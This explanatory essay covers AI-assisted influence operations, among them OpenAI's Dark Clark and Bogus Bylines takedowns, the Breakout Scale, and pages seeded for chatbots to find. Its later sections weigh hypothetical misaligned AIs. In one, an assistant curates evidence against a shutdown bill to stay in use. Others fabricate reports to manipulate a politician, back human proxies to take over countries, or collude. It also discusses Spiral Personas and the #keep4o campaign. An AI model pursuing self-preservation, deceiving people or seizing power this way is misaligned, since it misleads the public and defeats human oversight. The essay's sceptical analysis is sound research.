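OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the operators' accounts. It found that campaigns to place stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

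### A research centre with real researchers

The Russian operators ran an organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist, and OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after her. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* describes how the operators used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

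The researchers interviewed regional experts and wrote reports for the centre's website, where OpenAI counted more than 60 articles. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI's view that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They knew what they were researching and apparently did it in good faith. The experts they interviewed presumably didn't know about the Russian operation either.

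The centre's employees seem to have produced much of its published material themselves rather than using AI-generated text. The operators used ChatGPT to write administrative reports about salaries and whom to hire or dismiss. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of NBC News coverage, OpenAI inferred from these reports that the Russians controlled the centre rather than just working for it.

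The operators most likely used honest research about India to build a reputation for the centre. A front organisation with real staff and dozens of original articles can pass a quick check that would expose a newly created website. OpenAI called the centre "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But the operation's best-documented effects on the public came from forged letters and recordings, not from anything the researchers wrote.

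### From a forged letter to the European Parliament

The operators said that in Peru they had set up an email address imitating Lima's regional education authority and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine. They asked the schools to feature Stepan Bandera, who led a movement for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

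The operators said that some schools followed the instructions and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news outlet then reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that people who professed support for Bandera be banned from entry.

The people in this chain were unwitting in different ways. The teachers thought the education authority wanted the event. The journalists didn't know who had arranged it, so their reports could be accurate and still mislead readers about why a school in Lima was celebrating Bandera. The politician was reacting to the news. None of them had to be dishonest or even especially careless, though the school was perhaps careless in not phoning the authority to check.

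The operators claimed a similar success in Ecuador. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian news report, says they took credit for using a forged email address to persuade schools to hold ceremonies of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news reports that matched the story, along with a denial from the education ministry.

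In other parts of the campaign, the operators used AI more directly, creating fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings with ChatGPT. In one fake recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Another circulated in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

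Some of the people who shared that recording probably believed it and wanted to warn their neighbours. If so, they were unwitting intermediaries too, though nobody had recruited them. Official denials and fact-checks show that a claim spread widely enough to concern someone. They are poor evidence that the public ended up believing the claim, because people can learn from them that it is false.

### What the operators told their superiors

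The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and less often to make fake material. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI to save effort, much as other people do, and that this helped get them caught.

The reports are unreliable evidence of what the operation achieved. The operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. They also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian organisation said to have succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. These activities included graffiti against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and an invented story that he had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

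The operators who made those claims may have belonged to Politology and been describing their own work, or they may have been taking credit for somebody else's. OpenAI noticed that they asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but it couldn't establish that the same people were behind both.

Investigators therefore had to compare each claim with news reports, fact-checks and official statements, and could not confirm them all. There is evidence beyond the operators' word for the event that Extra reported and the Polish politician's response, but not for the photographs that schools supposedly sent back. OpenAI's own findings also call for some caution, because outsiders can't examine the closed accounts and the company has an interest in showing that it catches serious misuse.

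### Seven journalists who did not exist

In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, the unwitting people were editors. The operators invented seven foreign affairs journalists from the United States or other Western countries and offered articles under their names to online publications. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, many of them about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

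The editors may have seen which side an article favoured, but they were wrong about who had written it. Some of the invented journalists had social media accounts to make them look real, although in at least one case the platform's information showed that the accounts were based in Iran. OpenAI couldn't identify the operators but thought their activity resembled a company's campaign for a client.

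The operators set the aim and chose where to send the articles. They used ChatGPT to improve long drafts, write pitches to editors and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. Linvill thinks ChatGPT mattered because it helped them write English that sounded natural enough for real outlets to publish, which he said an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. The British experiments on writing assistance are consistent with his view, because AI made writers sound more confident and better educated than they were.

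The total of nearly 100 articles overstates how many times an editor was deceived, partly because some were republished copies. Daily Kos, an American progressive site that carried posts by one of the invented journalists, says the posts appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without prior staff review. The Middle East Monitor, a British-based outlet, is a clearer case of editors being deceived. NBC News found that it had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. The outlet told NPR that it was reviewing how it handles submissions.

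OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar method in an operation called No Bell. Articles by an invented academic appeared on African news sites, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). An invented academic, like an invented reporter, exploits busy editors' habit of judging unfamiliar contributors partly by their credentials.

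The Iranian comments did much worse than the articles. They typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports used a misleading calculation that made these results look better.

### The Breakout Scale

Many investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare results as different as an article in a small magazine and a remark by a politician. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, before he joined OpenAI. It rates an operation by how far its material has spread beyond the accounts and communities where the operators first posted it. Material has "broken out" when people outside those communities have begun to pass it on.

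| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on a single platform |
| 3 | It breaks out on several platforms but stays on social media |
| 4 | It reaches the mainstream media |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

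OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5, the first operation at that level it had disrupted, because of evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material. A Polish politician suggested an entry ban, which falls short of Category 6 because it was a suggestion rather than a policy. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the Iranian articles were rated Category 4 and the Iranian comments Category 2.

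The scale is practical because it relies on things an investigator can observe from outside. It doesn't measure whether people believe the content or how many people see it. A video with five million views on one platform could be in Category 2, while an article that four hundred people read in a small magazine could reach Category 4.

The higher categories also depend on intermediaries almost by definition. An operator can fill a platform with his own accounts and still remain in the lower half of the scale. To reach Category 4 or 5 he needs an editor, a reporter or a politician, and most such people will help only if they don't know who he is. The scale therefore measures fairly well whether an operation has found intermediaries, but it is a poor measure of what they achieved.

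### An institute with borrowed names

An influence operation can use the names of real people who have done nothing to take part. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website listed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. It also published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia over Western countries.

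OpenAI examined 36 articles that the Burke Institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. The Migration Policy Institute had published one of these, on migration governance, and Kate Hooper was among its real authors. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph.

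Howell was not an unwitting intermediary, because she passed nothing on. The operators used her name without her consent, and she would have disowned the article if someone had asked her. The researchers at the Social Research Center, by contrast, had done the work behind their reports and could have answered questions about it honestly and in detail. Questioning a sincere messenger may therefore make an operation more convincing, whereas a borrowed name lends it authority only until someone checks with the name's owner.

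The Burke Institute's claims about its experts and partners were easy to check. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's website listed at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. The site also claimed UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

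The institute issued a heated statement disputing the French newspaper Le Monde's reporting on OpenAI's findings. The statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial. The website lists no founder or leader and was still publishing when Brandt wrote.

Brandt's article opens by saying that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI describes a narrower use. It says its models did not generate the website's articles or country reports, and that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting them. They also used it to write replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform, and German posts critical of Ukraine for a channel on the messaging service Telegram. OpenAI can rule out only its own models, so the operators may have used another company's to produce the articles and reports. Some of the articles look like machine translations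 from a Slavic language.

A few real people may have acted as intermediaries. OpenAI found online traces of a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine what connected them to the operators, so it is unclear whether they knew of any Russian involvement.

OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3. Its posts typically got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, though the associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic websites. If they had succeeded, an honest researcher might have cited one of the papers and become the kind of messenger the operation lacked, someone who spread its claims without knowing their source.

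### Hired writers and hired stars

OpenAI compared the Social Research Center with a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet. That description fits Peace Data, which used unsuspecting freelancers and AI-generated faces for its editors. Six years later AI could do much more, but the Dark Clark operators still hired people to do the research.

Peace Data's writers were cheap and had little audience of their own. Tenet Media, an American video company, shows what an operator might pay for people who already have an audience. In September 2024 the US Department of Justice alleged that two employees of RT, a Russian state-controlled broadcaster, had helped launder ten million dollars in payments to a Tennessee company that the press widely identified as Tenet. The *Columbia Journalism Review* summarised the allegations a week later.

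Prosecutors said the company's founders, Lauren Chen and Liam Donovan, knew RT was funding it and hid this. At that time, neither faced criminal charges, and neither had spoken publicly about the allegations. Six right-wing commentators, who together had millions of followers, allegedly did not know about the funding. One received 400,000 dollars a month, plus a signing bonus of 100,000 dollars. Peace Data, by comparison, paid at most 250 dollars an article.

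The money supposedly came from a rich European, Eduard Grigoriann. According to the indictment, some commentators became uneasy when they could find no trace of him online and noticed that emails misspelled his name. The Russians produced a CV with a picture of him in a private jet, and the commentators eventually signed. Tim Pool, one of the six, said that if the allegations were true, he and the others were victims, and that nobody else had ever had editorial control of his show. Both claims could be true, because a commentator can be free to say what he thinks without knowing why he is being paid so much.

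These allegations don't involve AI, but they illustrate the old trade-off between a messenger's sincerity and an operator's control. The RT employees couldn't explain what they really wanted without revealing who they were. They allegedly grew frustrated that the commentators were promoting their own brands instead of Tenet, demanded at least one share a day, and invented a second person to repeat the demand in a group chat. When they wanted the company to post a video of the broadcaster Tucker Carlson admiring a Russian supermarket, someone complained in an internal chat that it felt like "overt shilling".

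Tenet published more than 2,000 videos, which drew over 16 million views on YouTube, or roughly 8,000 each. If the $10 million figure is right, each YouTube view cost about 60 cents, though the videos also appeared elsewhere. *Wired* analysed the captions of hundreds of them and found that "Ukraine" appeared about as often as "Christianity". The commentators talked much more about race, gender and other divisive domestic issues.

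How much this counts against the operation depends on its goal. If RT wanted Americans to stop supporting Ukraine, it got little for its money. According to the indictment, the videos often matched Russia's interest in amplifying divisions within the United States. Almost any angry video about American politics would serve that aim, including videos the same people would have made without Russian money.

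Some operators try to get real people to spread their message without hiring them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that drafted messages from invented people to encourage a real YouTuber. This costs less than a salary, and the YouTuber remains independent because he receives only what looks like support from his audience. The same report describes a campaign that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

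### Pages written for chatbots

An operator can also put material on the web for chatbots to find. Many chatbots search the internet before they answer, so a page that turns up in the search can shape the answer. The person who asked may then repeat the answer to others. She knows she is using AI, but she doesn't know that an influence operation wrote part of what the chatbot read, and the chatbot's developer may not know either.

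*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises a study Miller led at Demos, a British think tank. The study tested how five leading AI models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation linked to Prigozhin. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6 per cent fulfilled the operation's objective, and a further 30.9 per cent engaged with its claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate.

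The smaller figure is more informative because the second group may include answers that engage with a claim while doubting it, which could leave a reader more sceptical. Both figures describe how the models handled this operation's material. They don't show how often ordinary people ask questions that bring it up, and the study didn't examine the people who might repeat the models' answers.

The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links, across a set of websites that reinforced one another. Such a set can mislead even a careful journalist who looks for a second source. Suppose she finds a claim on three websites, each twice as likely to publish it if it were true than if it were false. If the sites work independently, they favour the claim by 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. If two of them copied the third, they favour it by only 2 to 1. If a single operator filled all three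 and would have published the claim whether or not it was true, they are no evidence for it.

Miller's team also found that 98 per cent of the pages it audited let AI companies' software copy their text without limit. Miller takes this as a sign that the operators set up their sites for machines to read. On its own, this is weak evidence of intent, because websites whose owners have never thought about AI often allow the same thing. The attempt to make one source look like many is stronger evidence.

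An operator who uses this route does not need to find a messenger, win their trust or pay them, but also cannot choose who the messenger is. Questions from a student and a television presenter can bring up the same page, and the operator will probably never learn which of them used it.

### Reach and changed minds

Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could generate content for influence operations but did not solve their main problem, which was getting it to people in a way that seemed credible. The cases from that year support his view. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* describes a campaign that commented on both sides of the American presidential election. Most of the social media posts OpenAI identified received few or no likes, shares or comments.

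Dark Clark and the Iranian articles got further, but more because of the messengers than because of the software. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". People set the aim in all the operations that used ChatGPT, and none of these cases involved an AI acting without an operator.

Most of the figures for reach are upper limits. One outlet that published articles by the invented journalists had nearly two million followers on Facebook, but only a fraction of a page's followers see any one post, and fewer open the article. The Iranian articles often drew few reactions on social media. A view on YouTube may last only a few seconds.

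An operation can reach a large, attentive audience without changing its opinions. The Polish politician who wanted to keep out Bandera's admirers may have held that opinion for years, and the news from Peru may have been only an occasion to express it. The viewers who sought out Tenet's commentators presumably liked them before Tenet existed. Measuring an operation's effect would require knowing what these people would have said and believed without it, and none of the reports on these cases measures that.

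An operation's effect on public opinion would be hard to measure even with a survey. Suppose an operation reached one adult in twenty in a country and moved each of them by two points on a 100-point scale, which would be a respectable result for a news article. Average opinion in the country would move by a tenth of a point. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people could easily be off by a point by chance, so it would miss the change. Neither the lack of a measured shift in opinion nor a Category 5 rating can therefore settle whether an operation succeeded.

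## Could an AI do this for aims of its own?

A misaligned AI might in theory influence the public through the same kinds of messengers that human operators use. Suppose the columnist is writing about a bill that would let a regulator switch off AI systems it considers dangerous, and her assistant has acquired the aim of staying in use. It gives her six accurate accounts of regulators who wrongly banned useful products, but leaves out the cases where a ban prevented harm. She writes against the bill in good faith, and so do hundreds of other writers who asked the same assistant.

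There is no documented case of an AI doing this for aims of its own. The argument for worrying about it has five premises, some with much more evidence than others.

1. An AI has an aim of its own that human support would advance. This is mostly an assumption. Researchers have drawn deceptive behaviour out of models in tests, which is a long way from showing that a model in public use has a lasting aim that depends on public opinion.
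2. People whom the public trusts rely on the AI for research and drafting. There is good evidence that they use it, since AI-generated text appears in newspapers and parliamentary statements. How far they depend on it for their conclusions is less clear.
3. The AI can slant what it supplies without the user noticing. Experiments support this, but in the experiments on writers' opinions the researchers chose the slant.
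4. Messengers adopt the slanted material, and it changes their audiences' minds. Editors have published articles by invented journalists, and AI-assisted paragraphs persuade readers slightly more than unassisted ones. Measurements of the whole path, from an AI through a trusted writer to her usual readers, are missing.
5. Nobody traces the messages back to their common source. This is partly an assumption. Newspaper writers rarely disclose that they used AI, but researchers who compared many outputs of the same model have found consistent slants.

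If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The premises are probably correlated to some extent, because a more capable AI would attract more users and also be better at hiding a slant. This correlation would raise the chance that all five are true. Even if they are, it follows only that an AI could influence the public in this way, not that it would choose to.

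This argument differs from the case of a lobby that secretly configures an assistant only in that the aim is the AI's own. Evidence about slanted assistants and the editors who trust them supports both equally, so it can't show that any AI has such an aim.

### Why an AI might need human support

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain how training can give an AI a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it stays in operation and can influence its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect systems with many different goals to try to preserve themselves, without any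 malice towards people.

Until robots are as dexterous and common as people, such an AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. It might therefore try to influence political leaders, or use social media to sway elections towards policies that suit it, such as more data centres and less regulation of AI. Persuasion is risky for the AI, because someone who resists may learn part of its plan and reveal it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could first build trust and then nudge a person who is already choosing between two options. Curated evidence would carry little risk of this kind, because if the columnist rejected the six accounts, she would learn only that her assistant's research was poor.

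They also imagine a dictator who knowingly helps an AI in return for technological or political advantages, though he might not know what it was trying to achieve. They don't estimate how likely any of this is, but they argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify caution even though nobody knows the probability.

An earlier version of the argument doesn't require the AI to intend anything. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. If machines held most of society's persuasive power, they argue, people's beliefs would come to match the machines'. Those beliefs would depend on the few people who run the systems, or on whatever the systems have an incentive to produce, which might include beliefs that make people more profitable customers. Competition between companies protects people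 only partly, because customers will abandon a product that tells them obvious falsehoods but not one whose falsehoods they can't detect.

Burtell and Woodside expected AI to make human intermediaries less important, since a system that talks directly to millions of people doesn't need some of them to persuade the others. But a human messenger, such as a columnist who has lived in her city for years, would make up for most of the weaknesses they see in AI persuaders. An AI has no body and no first-hand experience, people often distrust new technology, and it is unclear whether they conform to an AI's opinions as they do to those of the people around them.

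### A politician and a portfolio of proxies

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay from 2026, imagines an AI that sets out to convince a busy politician that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI tells him so directly, and over a month he seems to find confirmation elsewhere. His chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which the AI fabricated, shows that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have consistently been misguided. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on an issue the adviser told him to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence against its claim, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

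The chief of staff is an unwitting intermediary, and his remark may even be true. The politician counts him, the report and the emails as separate sources, although all lead back to the same AI. The politician also has good reason to trust the AI. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The essay argues against picturing a persuasive AI as a salesman, because trusting it will usually be in people's interest and a lie will look just like the rest of its advice.

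Suppose the AI tells the politician 200 surprising things in a year, and 199 of them are true. If he believes them all, he will be right 99.5 per cent of the time. To be sure of catching the lie, he would have to check every claim, which would take 400 hours if each check took two. He could save most of that time by checking only the claims that would lead him to do something drastic, such as dismissing a colleague. In this case, he could start by talking to the adviser.

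The essay limits its claim to beliefs that are surprising but not absurd. It assumes that nobody has taken precautions, that the AI is trying hard to deceive, and that different AIs will collude. It also suggests that a foreign state might have given the AI its aim by tampering with its training, in which case the AI would have an operator after all.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another essay, is about gaining power rather than changing public opinion. It suggests that a superintelligent AI could take over a country through a human proxy, someone who rises to power with its help and then serves its aims. The essay considers it more realistic that the AI would support a "portfolio" of ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as evidence that individuals can gain this much power.

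If each of fifty proxies had a 2 per cent chance of success, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. But the chances of fifty people who take advice from the same AI aren't independent, because if one of them revealed where his advice came from, he could ruin the chances of the other forty-nine.

The essay's scenario could work even if the proxy knew that an AI was helping him. According to the essay, the head of an AI company would be an especially useful proxy because such a company's chatbot can already reach almost a billion people, which would give the AI direct access to the public as well as influence through one man. The essay doesn't predict that events will happen this way, on the grounds that an AI would probably find much quicker routes to power.

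### Objections and replies

An AI would have few chances to influence officials if governments adopted it slowly, as they often do with new technology, but according to the essay about the politician, adoption is already well under way. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The essay also reports that a Canadian party leadership candidate who opposed the loss of jobs to AI, or possibly his staff, used ChatGPT to answer questions on Reddit. These examples show that people in politics use AI, but not that they let it decide whom to trust. Influence through columnists would require less dependence on AI, since a columnist would only have to let it choose her background reading.

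People also tend to resist claims that threaten their interests or identity. According to the essay, an AI can get around this by presenting almost any claim as good for the listener, for instance by telling a politician that it will help him win re-election. The AI that beat the debaters won over many people who had opposed its position, but most of its effect faded within months, and these people had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Persuading someone to dismiss a trusted adviser is a much harder test. An AI that wanted to reach the public could avoid some of this resistance by helping writers who already leaned its way.

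A rival AI might expose the lie if the columnist put her question to another company's assistant and it found the cases that her own had left out. According to the essay, the second AI would have to be both willing to expose the first and in a position to do so. Bengio and colleagues argue that two AIs might collude without anyone programming them to, if both could achieve their goals more easily at people's expense. They think this is especially likely between copies of the same AI, which have the same goals.

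This reply matters because, without collusion, a second assistant could easily undo the effect of curated evidence. Two AIs can also agree without colluding, since models from different companies lean the same way on many topics. If they disagree openly, the politician might, according to the essay, side with the AI he prefers or dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake. The columnist is in a better position because, once the second assistant has shown her the missing cases, she can check them herself instead of deciding which assistant to trust.

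The essay doubts that the truth will win out just because people harmed by a lie usually object to it, partly because the AI may be choosing which objections the politician sees and summarising them for him. It points out that tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe, although others tried to correct them. The comparison is imperfect because the executives had a financial reason to deny the evidence. A columnist with no stake in the bill might be easier to correct.

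The essay on proxies grew out of an argument with a friend who thought power was something like an efficient market, in which people soon notice a new way of gaining an advantage and push back. The essay argues that dictators have seized power anyway, and that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did. It acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, but its examples are all famous successes, so they can't show how often an AI's proxies would succeed.

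Recent influence operations offer better evidence on this point, and it is discouraging. Society may adapt to a particular website or account much faster than to a method. Journalists learned to watch for invented editors when Peace Data was exposed in 2020, but five years later real editors began publishing articles by invented journalists.

A commenter on the same essay doubted that AI would soon persuade better than people do. Persuading others has long helped humans reproduce, the commenter argued, so evolution has probably honed the mind for it much more than for mathematics, where superhuman AI should come first. The commenter thought that training could make an AI more persuasive, but that feedback would be slow, because an AI can quickly check whether its code runs but may take a long time to learn whether it has changed somebody's mind. Another commenter suggested that an AI could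 test arguments on simulated people. Feedback from real people can also be quick, at least in a short conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues used it to train more persuasive chatbots.

Feedback through a columnist would be much slower. Suppose one version of a briefing convinces 10 per cent of columnists and a better version convinces 12 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, an AI would have to try each version on about 3,800 columnists to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A popular assistant might have that many writers among its users, but it would still have to connect each published column with an earlier conversation and learn from the result. Chatbots don't ordinarily keep training themselves after release. Even if one did, the columns wouldn't show it what their readers came to believe.

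Coordination is another obstacle. A chatbot holds a huge number of separate conversations, and the copy that advises the politician may not know what another copy has told his chief of staff. The essay about the politician says mass persuasion is harder without shared memory, but suggests that copies could coordinate through shared documents. Its story seems to require some such coordination, because the report, the emails and the AI's advice all have to support the same accusation in the same month.

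Copies of an AI could influence many columnists without communicating with each other, if they all had the same aim and each slanted its answers in the same direction. But copies acting separately couldn't coordinate the timing of a campaign, or stop together when one journalist became suspicious. It would also be hard to prove that they had an aim, because an accidental bias from training could produce the same pattern.

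### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its conversational language model, LaMDA, used discriminatory language. According to Burtell and Woodside, he began to suspect while talking with the model that it was sentient, and later became convinced. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on administrative leave. Lemoine then took his claims to the public.

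LaMDA influenced Lemoine, who had professional standing, and he argued its case to a wide audience. But he knew that LaMDA was an AI and said so, because his claim was about the AI itself. Google had not meant the model to convince him, and Burtell and Woodside describe the persuasion as inadvertent. Nothing in their account suggests that LaMDA chose him for his position or was trying to reach the public through him.

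### Spiral Personas

A larger group of people began posting on behalf of chatbots in 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) calls the characters these chatbots adopted "Spiral Personas" because they wrote so often about spirals, recursion and awakening. Typically, a GPT-4o user had conversations in April that they later described as awakening an AI. In May they introduced it on Reddit with a long AI-written manifesto about its own consciousness. Many users then campaigned for AI rights or posted "seeds", short texts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. By the summer, AI was writing almost every comment that some of these accounts posted.

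Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. She used no AI in the research, in case it sabotaged her findings. Because she looked for accounts that fitted the pattern rather than sampling chatbot users, her work can't show how common the pattern was. She names drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no control group to show how many people with those traits used GPT-4o without having such an experience.

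Lopez calls most of these characters parasitic, because they reinforced users' false beliefs and used them to spread. A commenter on her post objected that the users might be misguided altruists, since anyone who sincerely believed a sentient being was in trouble might well post strange texts to help it. The commenter added that parasites don't usually have willing hosts. Lopez replied that something can be just as much a parasite when its host is willing. She also thought the AI had given many users an inflated sense of their own importance, while other commenters suspected it had only strengthened what was already there. Settling this would take records of the conversations from the beginning, and Lopez found only a few transcripts.

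Either way, the users knew they were posting an AI's words and usually said so. They may not have known that the chatbot was flattering them, which is a narrower kind of ignorance. Their audience was also limited, because moderators of ordinary forums quickly shut down these posts and many users moved to forums created for such posts, where readers were already interested in AI sentience.

Lopez found an exchange on Reddit in which two chatbot characters switched to base64, a standard way of encoding text that looks like gibberish but is easy to decode. She presumes that the users who posted the messages no longer knew what they said. She decoded some and found explicit commitments to non-violence and preserving life. However, the messages were for another chatbot and were not an attempt to influence public opinion.

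Lopez thinks it possible that some of the characters were deliberately trying to make it easier for a later AI to take over, but more likely that the behaviour emerged without a plan. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that develops her idea, argues that what reproduces is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the chatbot's character is only a symptom of it. Texts that lead people to repost them will become more common even if they have no aim, just as a chain letter can. A chatbot character could even be sincerely friendly while the pattern that produced it harmed users as it spread.

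The essay predicted that if selection of this kind is strong, distinct variants should develop for different routes, with some suited to Reddit, for example, and others to long private relationships. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

The similarity between accounts doesn't show that the chatbots were working together either. Many people were using the same model, which may have been prone to write about spirals after a short prompt. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez herself told Rolling Stone that the AI systems were not coordinating and that people were organising themselves around them.

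### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users also campaigned to keep GPT-4o available. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Supporters protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI permanently retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The supporters were well organised. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes a "global coalition of AI users and developers". National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports a petition with more than 20,000 signatures and letters to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. The campaign was still active in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from 量子位. By then, one supporter was asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make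 up a trained model, so that it would survive even if the company stopped running it.

Researchers have mostly asked what the supporters wanted and why. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from the first two days of protest, and found that users often described the model as a trusted partner or an "AI boyfriend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent expressed practical dependence on it, such as for work. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, though the evidence is only correlational.

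The largest of these studies, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and found that supporters valued the relationship they had built with GPT-4o, doubted that the new models were adequate replacements, and questioned how OpenAI had handled the change. These are ordinary reasons for customers to protest, and they would explain the campaign even if GPT-4o had never encouraged it.

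There is little evidence of how many of the appeals GPT-4o wrote. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 post in which an OpenAI employee known as roon said he was receiving private messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". He gave no count and didn't explain how he could tell. He was also not neutral, since Wu records that he later called the model insufficiently aligned and hoped it would "die soon".

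Even if he was right, people who used ChatGPT every day would naturally ask it to help them write to OpenAI, and a chatbot that drafts a letter on request is doing what its user wants. It would be more worrying if the model had brought up its retirement itself and suggested the letter. Only the conversations could show which happened. AI help may also have made the campaign look more determined than it was, since it tends to make writers sound more confident and extreme.

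*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model having any aim. If customers protest when a company withdraws a model they are attached to, models that inspire attachment will tend to last longer. Later models may also inherit their traits. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

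Lopez wondered whether GPT-4o's return in August 2025 had been more than luck and noted that future models would know such a campaign could work. That is a reason to watch later models, but not evidence that GPT-4o planned anything.

### What a planned campaign would look like

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used false identities with a real person. A covert campaign might use this kind of deception, but the deception alone does not amount to such a campaign.

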